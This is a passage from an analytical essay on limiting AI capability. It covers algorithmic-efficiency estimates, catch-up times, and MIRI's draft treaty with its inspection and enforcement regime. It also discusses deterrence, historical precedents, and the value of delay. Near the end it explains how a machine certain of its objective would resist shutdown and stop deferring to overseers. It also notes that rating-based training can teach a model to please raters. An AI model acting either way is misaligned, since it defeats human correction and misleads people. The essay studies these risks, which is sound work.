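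That is roughly the figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the required pre-training compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Amodei guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

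Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked from test scores. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate better methods from bigger budgets, they looked at Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share their methods and data and differ mainly in size. Within a generation, capability rose by about 0.168 points each time training compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the leading models of all developers, capability at constant compute rose by about 0.297 points a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply its compute each year by

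*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The answer is very sensitive to the 0.168, which is an average over three generations with four models in each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index combining ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell. The median drop was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own subjective weights was about 60-fold.

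Estimates from individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and a critic in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* said this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The critic also said that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute had distorted the results. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Scher and the critic still made similar predictions. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, with a twentieth of its training compute, while the critic expected about a thirteenth.

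In Epoch AI's post, one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The researcher adds that this guess might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while Scher's also includes gains from later training and from distillation. He tested reasoning models at their highest effort, which makes models that spend more compute on each answer appear to need less training compute than they otherwise would. He also measured how quickly others reach a level that somebody has already reached. That can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the level can be reached and can learn from the model that reached it first.

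The data are also poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Scher's method selects the models with the lowest compute, so it tends to select those whose compute estimates are too low. The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but the 60-fold differences between companies contradict this. Because of this assumption, according to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

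A more basic problem is that some methods save more compute the more of it a developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations made little difference, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold. The exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to match a fairly weak transformer, and 29 times as much to match a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the amounts of compute used in 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved about 3,400-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, about 88% of that gain came from moving to transformers and better balancing model size against the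 amount of data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute, the gain over the same years might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

If they are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions came from applying a few inventions at ever larger scale, and a limit on scale would also limit the gains. But they extended their curves across about five orders of magnitude, and they did not test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for much of the progress. Also, a developer with a tenth of today's frontier compute still works at a large scale and already benefits from the transformer. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a tenth of that is about half of what GPT-4 used.

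Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer some evidence for low rates. They used data from thousands of models to estimate the best score developers could reach on each of six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the six, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but on mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. A fixed ceiling on compute might therefore keep some abilities roughly constant for years while others continued to improve.

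### How long a frozen frontier stays ahead

Suppose the leading developers stop, and their best model took *C* FLOP to train. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a model of the same capability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ. A rival with a fraction *f* of the leaders' compute can train it once *C*/*g*ᵗ has fallen to *fC*, which happens when *gᵗ* = 1/*f*, or

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*).

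The same reasoning applies to a compute ceiling. If each FLOP becomes *g* times as effective every year, keeping capability constant requires dividing the ceiling by *g* every year. The last column of the table starts from Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | Catch-up time with 1% | Ceiling needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
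| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, made the same calculation in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He found that with a halving time of eight months, a rogue actor with 10% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. These figures match the first row of the table, apart from rounding. Eight months is the slowest of the well-known estimates. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, which would make both times less than half as long.

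The last row is doubtful because it implies that after two years, a developer could equal a 10²⁷ FLOP model with slightly less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, did use about as much compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on a standard test of knowledge, but Epoch AI infers from results like this a gain of only 2 to 5 times a year. A rate of 60 might describe a short burst of catching up, helped by distillation from better models. A developer trying to pass the frontier has no better model to learn from, so the lower rates are probably right for adjusting a ceiling, and the higher ones for estimating how soon an outsider will match existing models.

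A fixed ceiling on training compute would slow the frontier considerably, even if nobody lowered it. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute. A fixed ceiling would leave only the efficiency gain, which is about 40% of the former pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, about 60% would remain. Mertens and colleagues give compute an even larger role at the frontier, attributing 80 to 90% of performance there to it. The best model in their last period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best in their first, while methods shared across the field had improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

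Below the frontier, their figures are much less favourable to a limit. Among the major developers, the compute needed for one modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds until the dangerous training runs were too small to find. Its extreme case is a single consumer graphics card, which performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. That is about one part in 30,000 of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. By the formula, and ignoring the card's small memory, a year's work on it would match that run after about nine years if efficiency tripled every year, or after two and a half if it rose 60-fold every year. Nobody knows whether efficiency can improve that far.

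### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds the rival's compute constant. If the rival could also expand its compute fivefold a year, as the leaders have done, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would close a tenfold gap in ten months instead of 2.1 years. Whether it can expand depends mostly on chips. Carlsmith points out that advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses. A government that controlled those suppliers could keep most rivals from growing, but it couldn't stop the chips already in use from working. A rival with a steady budget would also still gain a little as hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that improvement at about 1.3 times a year for the same money, which would cut the 2.1 years to 1.7.

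A rival can also catch up in training but remain behind in use. With a tenth of the leaders' chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally good and equally efficient model. This matters a lot if the danger comes from large numbers of AIs doing research, but hardly at all if one copy can do the damage. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each, a price at which a shortage of chips wouldn't protect anybody.

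The formula also uses a value of *g* from a period when everyone was racing, and a freeze would change it. The followers Scher studied could learn from a stream of better models. After a freeze, they could distil the last frontier model, but they would have no better one to help them reproduce it more cheaply. Fewer people would be working on efficiency, and they would have less compute for experiments. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause substantially reduces this work.

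How much efficiency research would slow depends on whether it needs large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues think it often does, because an idea that works well only at scale can look mediocre in a small test. Developers also report that some ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. Without large runs, researchers would have trouble telling which ideas work at scale.

Barnett estimated how much computation went into developing each of the 36 innovations he studied. Half of them would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed to use more than the training compute of GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But those innovations may not account for half of the gain, since Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes produced nearly all of it. Barnett also found that the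 compute used for the more compute-intensive innovations was doubling every year, so research may depend on large experiments more than it used to.

Researchers would adapt as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them, so even a brilliant discovery would achieve little under a compute ceiling. But the paper also suggests that the past decade's methods may favour large scale because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited this. A ceiling would reward researchers for finding methods that work well with little compute, which nobody has searched for as hard.

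### AI that does the research

AI may do the most to shorten catch-up times. If AI systems double the pace of efficiency research, each year brings two years' worth of progress, so a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold and every catch-up time is cut in half. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, makes a doubling plausible for a leading company. But a rogue project would have only the models it had trained, downloaded or stolen, and fewer chips to run them on.

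*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could turn into recursive self-improvement, with many copies working around the clock. It adds that a shortage of compute could dampen the effect, and that there is little evidence yet about how strong it would be. Epoch AI's post leans towards a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the compute would need ten weeks, and one with a hundredth would need less than five months.

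### How long a limit on compute alone could hold

The most favourable case for a limit combines the low estimate of efficiency gains with a large effect on research. If efficiency had been tripling each year and the limit halved that pace, a rival with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need 4.2 years to match them, and a rival with a hundredth would need more than eight. At Epoch AI's best guess, with no slowdown, the first rival would need one year and the second two. If AI then doubled the pace of research, those times would fall to six months and a year, about the same as at Scher's figure of a 60-fold gain each year without any help from AI.

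Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years if it tightened its compute standards as methods improved. He doubts it could do so for decades. His estimate looks reasonable if outsiders have around a hundredth of the leaders' compute and AI doesn't speed up their research much. It looks optimistic if they have a tenth, unless the limit slows research a lot. Even a short delay could be worth having, since he expects the first years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

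Governments have little influence over *g*, which researchers cannot yet measure to within a factor of ten, but they have more over *f*. Reducing outsiders' compute from a tenth of the leaders' to a hundredth doubles the catch-up time, whatever the rate of progress, because ln(100) is twice ln(10).

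## Whether an agreed limit could be enforced, and what it would cost

To hold outsiders to a small fraction of the leaders' computing power, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, check what their owners do with them and act against anyone who cheats. MIRI has published an unusually detailed plan for this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. They believe the treaty would work if governments adopted it now, but concede that neither country is worried enough to do so.

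They want both the United States and China in the agreement because partial restraint would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not make others stop, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

### What the treaty would ban

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4 and a thousandth of the ceiling Aguirre proposed. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than that. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the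 site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit compute because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do.

Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The threshold of 16 is based on what someone could do with unmonitored chips. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP, which would require permission, in about a week, but would need two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be banned.

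The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training across many small, scattered clusters, or improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Without the research ban, the limit on hidden chips would soon fail. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, then after two years the hidden cluster could do in 81 days what once took it two years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

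### How inspectors would check

The hardest part of enforcing a limit is probably finding small clusters of chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide because of its size and power demand, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. At that size, police would have to work from sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and treaty members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

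At a declared site, inspectors would have to distinguish between running an existing model, which the treaty allows, and training a new one. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let existing models run. Inspectors could also measure power use and repeat a small sample of the operator's declared jobs to check that the results match. If an operator falsifies 5% of its records and inspectors repeat 60 jobs chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false record is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

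Scher and colleagues' scheme would let existing models run without much scrutiny of their work because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's own AI accounts for most of the company's recent speed-up suggests that some models can now do so. If so, inspectors would need to know what each model was working on, which is much harder to check.

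Governments would enforce the research ban by monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate from the contributors named in technical reports that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people with the relevant skills and keep track of where they worked. Anyone who reported a violation could get asylum abroad. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. Starting in 1994, they did this for Soviet weapons scientists through the International Science and Technology Center, which found them peaceful work.

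### What would happen to a violator

A country under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council called for an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. The other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was proportionate and stopped once the danger had passed.

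These rules would work better against small countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. The council decides by consensus, and those two would at first be its only members, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would have to rely on its own spies and threats to hold the other to the agreement.

A violator could also move fast. On the assumptions used for the 16-chip cluster, 100,000 H100s would take 12 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the size of the largest runs so far. A country that expelled the inspectors could finish such a run before sanctions had any effect. One run of that size would not necessarily produce superintelligence, so other countries would probably have longer to respond, but nobody can say how much longer. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating the chips and the factories that make them, so that a violator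 might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing everything else the chips can do.

### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, has since listed 15 developments that would make such a plan harder or impossible to carry out. In *The Closing Window*, which MIRI published in August 2026, he also judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

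| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities by running longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered small clusters; failure of research bans; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
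| Possible | Deception of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; unwillingness to punish violators |

Chips become hard to track when smugglers move them without records, or when governments that expect a ban stockpile them at military sites. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the world's chips, the missing 1% might be enough for a dangerous training run.

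Barnett worries most that somebody will train a catastrophically dangerous model before any limit is in place. He includes models that could help build a more dangerous successor or be modified into one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer that deleted its model could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. Governments would then have to watch every cluster large enough to run the model, including very small ones.

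Several political obstacles could disappear if leaders changed their minds, as those who now refuse inspections might after a frightening accident. But by then developers might have published methods and weights that nobody can take back. Barnett therefore recommends cheaper steps now. Governments would register existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries. They would also require developers to report what their models can do.

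Someone who doubts the danger could support these steps, since they keep a choice open without making it. But they have drawbacks. Small firms that have to rent computing power would depend on a handful of cloud companies, and a government could use a chip-locating system for other purposes. Barnett also admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is. He takes this as a reason to act early, but it also means the point may already have passed.

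### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), like Katzke and Futerman, describe a state's incentive to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it is complete. The state would have this incentive even if it expected the rival to lose control of the system, since that would put everyone at risk. It could secretly corrupt the training run or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. A state that expects such an attack will not start the project.

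They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they propose that states announce in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Carlsmith thinks such a regime could be dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if a state learns to defend its projects against sabotage. It also depends on better information than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival has to judge from outside how close an AI project is to success, and strike before it gets there. A strike that comes too late achieves nothing, and one based on a false alarm may start a war between nuclear powers. Bombing also doesn't destroy copies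 of the weights stored elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge of how to start again.

Even if deterrence worked perfectly, it might not keep AI weak. States would have the most reason to sabotage a project that was pulling ahead of their own. If they all advanced at about the same pace, they could reach superintelligence together without anyone provoking an attack.

Sabotage has the advantage of requiring no agreement or trust. MIRI's treaty also ultimately relies on the threat of attack, but its inspections would give members earlier warning, and its written limits would make it clearer what counts as a provocation.

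### Promising not to use the advantage

Another way to prevent such attacks is to reduce the fear behind them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" to mean the United States convincing its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. This differs from capability restraint because the United States might still build the AI.

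A promise is more convincing if breaking it would harm whoever made it. For example, a president who breaks a public promise damages his country's reputation. But a state that secretly hoped to dominate the world might gladly accept that damage once nobody was strong enough to punish it. Its rivals also have to worry about the next president, and about how such power might change the current one. Patell and Guest therefore also look for measures that would make domination difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it, though some of the most promising measures depend on technology that does not exist yet.

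They argue that the promise doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 20% chance that the United States will use AI to destroy it. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide such power, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplying these gives 24%, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower the last figure to 60%, the total falls to 18% and the rival holds back. But if the rival were certain about the first two points, the promises would have to lower the last figure to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why reassurance is easier while the future of the technology is uncertain.

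Such promises might make a limit easier to agree on, because a country that is less afraid of its rival has less reason to cheat. They would not limit capability or make a superintelligent system easier to control.

### Three precedents

Whether a country cheats on an agreement depends on what it could gain and on its chance of being caught. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth *G*, that detection costs the cheat *L*, and that the chance of detection is *d*. Cheating pays when (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, so inspectors can deter it only if

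*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

To deter violations, inspectors need to catch more than half of them if the gain from a violation equals the penalty, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. Detection is easier when the forbidden activity is visible and requires a scarce input.

| | Gain from cheating | Visibility | Scarce input to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Low | None |
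| Nuclear weapons | Large | Fairly high | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Low in the laboratory | None that anyone tracks |
| Frontier AI | Possibly enormous, or negative | High for large training runs, low for research | Advanced chips |

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

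Carlsmith compares secret research on AI methods to the Soviet bioweapons program, because both kinds of research take place in ordinary-looking buildings. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice any large secret AI project that involves many researchers and chips. The Soviet case suggests that it would be a mistake to rely on researchers alone to expose such a project. It does support Scher and colleagues' proposal to offer whistleblowers asylum, though Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet program, came forward 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

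Nuclear non-proliferation has done better. The treaty has 191 members, and its inspectors monitor more than 700 declared sites with cameras, seals and visits. Rivals have also accepted intrusive checks on each other's weapons. Under START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Inspectors who visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s missed a secret weapons programme. The world has survived these failures, but it might not survive a single failure to control superintelligence.

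Training frontier AI models resembles making nuclear weapons in that both need large, visible plants and an input that few suppliers can make, which for AI is advanced chips. But businesses also want these chips in enormous numbers for civilian use, and better methods keep reducing how many are needed to train a model of a given capability. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has changed much less because it depends mainly on physics. A trained model can also be copied onto a drive, unlike enriched uranium.

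Human cloning, which Aguirre cites, is the most encouraging case and probably the least similar to AI. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, and many countries have banned the cloning of people. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations agreed only on a non-binding declaration. There is little to gain from it, because the technique is unreliable (the sheep was the one success in 277 attempts), would probably produce sick children, and would not make a country stronger. Even so, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar norm when he announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and he went to prison. Professional disapproval and domestic law could deter most AI researchers too, but AI offers far more money and power to those who ignore them.

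Enforcing a limit on AI looks like controlling nuclear technology as long as dangerous systems need huge data centres, and more like controlling biological weapons as the necessary computing power falls. Unusually, a government that cheated may end up worse off. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everybody would not want to cheat even if nobody was watching, but one that thought it could control the system might expect to gain more than it could from nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to be good enough to deter the more optimistic government.

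### What a delay is worth

If making AI safe takes longer than building it, going ahead without delay leads to disaster. Carlsmith complains that people who oppose any restraint often do not acknowledge this. If they admit that this could realistically happen, he says, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the futures where it does.

He also takes the harm from delay seriously. About 60 million people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. This is Kurzweil's argument about cancer patients on a larger scale. In 2026 Nick Bostrom analysed delay from the point of view of people now alive. On his assumptions, a delay of up to a few years can benefit them, but a delay of a decade or more generally doesn't, even if the initial danger is very high, because the benefit depends on how fast the danger falls.

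In a simplified model, safe superintelligence would end ordinary death, and about 0.75% of people die each year until it arrives. For people now alive, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe outcome by more than about 0.75% of its current value. If a year of safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 80% to 85%, a gain of about 6%, and the delay is well worth it. If a later year cuts the risk only from 5% to 4.8%, the gain is about 0.2%, and people now alive would do better to go ahead.

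The answer changes if future generations count. Carlsmith then compares the gain from waiting with the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. He puts that chance at about 0.1% a year, and by that standard even the later year is worth waiting for. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for at least several years. But he rejects waiting for something close to proof of safety, because the other dangers continue in the meantime and may grow as weaker AI helps people design pathogens.

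### Barriers that political will does not remove

Real governments would not coordinate so well, even if they were frightened enough to try. Carlsmith expects some countries to refuse to join and others to cheat or pull out. He thinks secret research on methods would be much harder to stop than secret data centres. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing such research, governments would need a surveillance system that he finds frightening in itself.

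OpenAI was partly right when it objected in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance. Monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty would begin with data centres, chip factories and a few thousand specialists, which is far from watching everyone. It could stay that limited if the treaty's ban on research worked, but otherwise governments would have to choose between monitoring many more people and giving up the limit on AI.

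If a limit is supposed to rise as safety improves, someone also has to judge developers' safety evidence. Within one country, a regulator can do this without passing a company's secrets to competitors, much as aviation authorities do when they certify aircraft. Carlsmith doubts that rival countries could find examiners both sides trusted. An American developer would have to show its best methods to a body that might include Chinese agents, and any leak could speed up secret projects. MIRI's treaty mostly avoids this problem while AI isn't advancing, because permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP use only approved methods, but the problem would return as soon as a member wanted to build something new.

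### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. An international authority strong enough to stop the United States or China from building AI could also abuse that power. The danger is greater if governments merge all advanced development into one project, or if one country uses its own AI to gain military supremacy and then forces the others to stop. He worries much less about a company slowing down on its own or about ordinary domestic regulation.

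Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They expect that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty that prevents this would give governments time to set up checks on that power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and writing an expiry date into the rules. These measures might help, but no one has tested them on an authority with this much power.

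Restraint might also cause democracies to lose their lead. They might regulate themselves while authoritarian states do not, or a pause might give those states time to catch up and a chance to learn their rivals' methods from shared inspections. In principle, an agreement could hold every country at its current level. MIRI's proposed treaty comes close to this, but MIRI accepts that it would give up America's technological lead. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that this is a real loss. The loss matters less to someone who expects that nobody could control a superintelligence, because on that view the race would have no lasting winner.

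### Whether the danger is too speculative

All these burdens are hard to justify to someone who doubts the danger is serious. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task.

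Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this use of numbers in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligence or an accepted theory for deriving an estimate. In their view, the published figures are therefore guesses that look like measurements, and they argue that a government needs better grounds to restrict people's freedom. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend making society more resilient to misuse and accidents, and they warn that trying to stop AI from spreading would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

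Their objection is strong against a treaty that could lead to bombing. Enforcement might set off a war, and that risk, though as speculative as the danger the treaty is meant to prevent, should be weighed against it. But nobody can show that the danger is negligible if it can't be estimated. That favours measures that would be useful whether the danger is serious or negligible, such as registering chips and testing models, with stricter ones to follow if the tests reveal something alarming. Carlsmith asks sceptics what evidence would change their minds and what they would then do. This is a fair question, but MIRI replies that a government that waits for such evidence may find it too late to act.

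### A few years or for ever

Many of these objections depend on how long the limit lasts. Almost nobody in this debate wants a permanent ban. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no limit would hold forever. MIRI's treaty would end once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year limit might reduce the danger substantially, but they plan for decades because nobody knows how hard the problems are.

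The argument that a limit would delay AI's benefits is weak against a delay of two or three years and very strong against a permanent ban, which would give up whatever only a superintelligence can provide. Secret research is also a smaller problem for a short delay, because a project with few chips needs time to catch up, but over decades it might defeat the limit. An emergency authority could become permanent under either policy, because governments often keep powers they acquired for a short emergency, but a longer ban would give them more time to abuse those powers.

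How long the limit would have to last also depends on what people do with the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use it to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the alignment problem themselves. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological methods. He would rather have AI systems do most of the safety research, which could be much faster but would require a treaty that leaves them enough computing power.

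A short delay could be followed by a sudden jump in the size of training runs if chip factories keep working through it. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent years, the largest possible training run would become 125 times bigger over a three-year pause. MIRI's treaty would let the council cap chip production to prevent this. Governments could also raise the limit in steps, checking the safety evidence at each one, which is how Carlsmith thinks restraint should normally work.

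Under MIRI's draft, however, the United States and China would both have to agree to every step. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against pressure to relax the rules too soon. It would also let either country make a temporary limit permanent, at least until the other withdrew. An expiry date would prevent that, but either country could then end the limit by declining to renew it.

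## Making advanced systems controllable as the alternative

A temporary limit on AI capability can end safely only if people have learned by then to control more capable systems. They need methods that keep a system safe even when its decisions surprise them, because Yampolskiy's proof rules out predicting every decision of a system smarter than they are. Researchers have mainly tried to make machines defer to people, to have weaker overseers check stronger systems, to prove mathematically that a system stays within set bounds, and to build systems that don't pursue goals.

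### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers are wrong to give machines fixed objectives. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve anything while off. He proposed building machines that aim for whatever people want, start out unsure what that is, and learn about it from how people behave.

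In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out why such a machine would accept an off switch. Suppose a machine that runs a factory could make a change that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Making the change at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first, and the owner knows whether the change is good, the owner will allow it only if it is, so asking is worth 6 on average. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of an action, asking somebody who always judges correctly is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the average value of acting at once or the value of doing nothing.

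The machine has less reason to ask as it becomes surer that a change is good. If the owner misjudges one proposal in ten, asking is still worth 5 in this example. But once the machine is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.8 and asking only 8.9, so it will act without asking. This becomes a problem if its designers' model of human wishes leaves out something people care about, because the machine may then become confident of the wrong answer and stop deferring just when people need to correct it. This is the weakest step in Russell's approach, and greater intelligence doesn't fix it, because a superhuman machine would have good grounds for thinking that people often misjudge.

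It is also unclear how to give a language model this kind of uncertainty. The factory machine calculates averages from stated probabilities. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to please the raters instead.

### Weaker overseers for stronger systems

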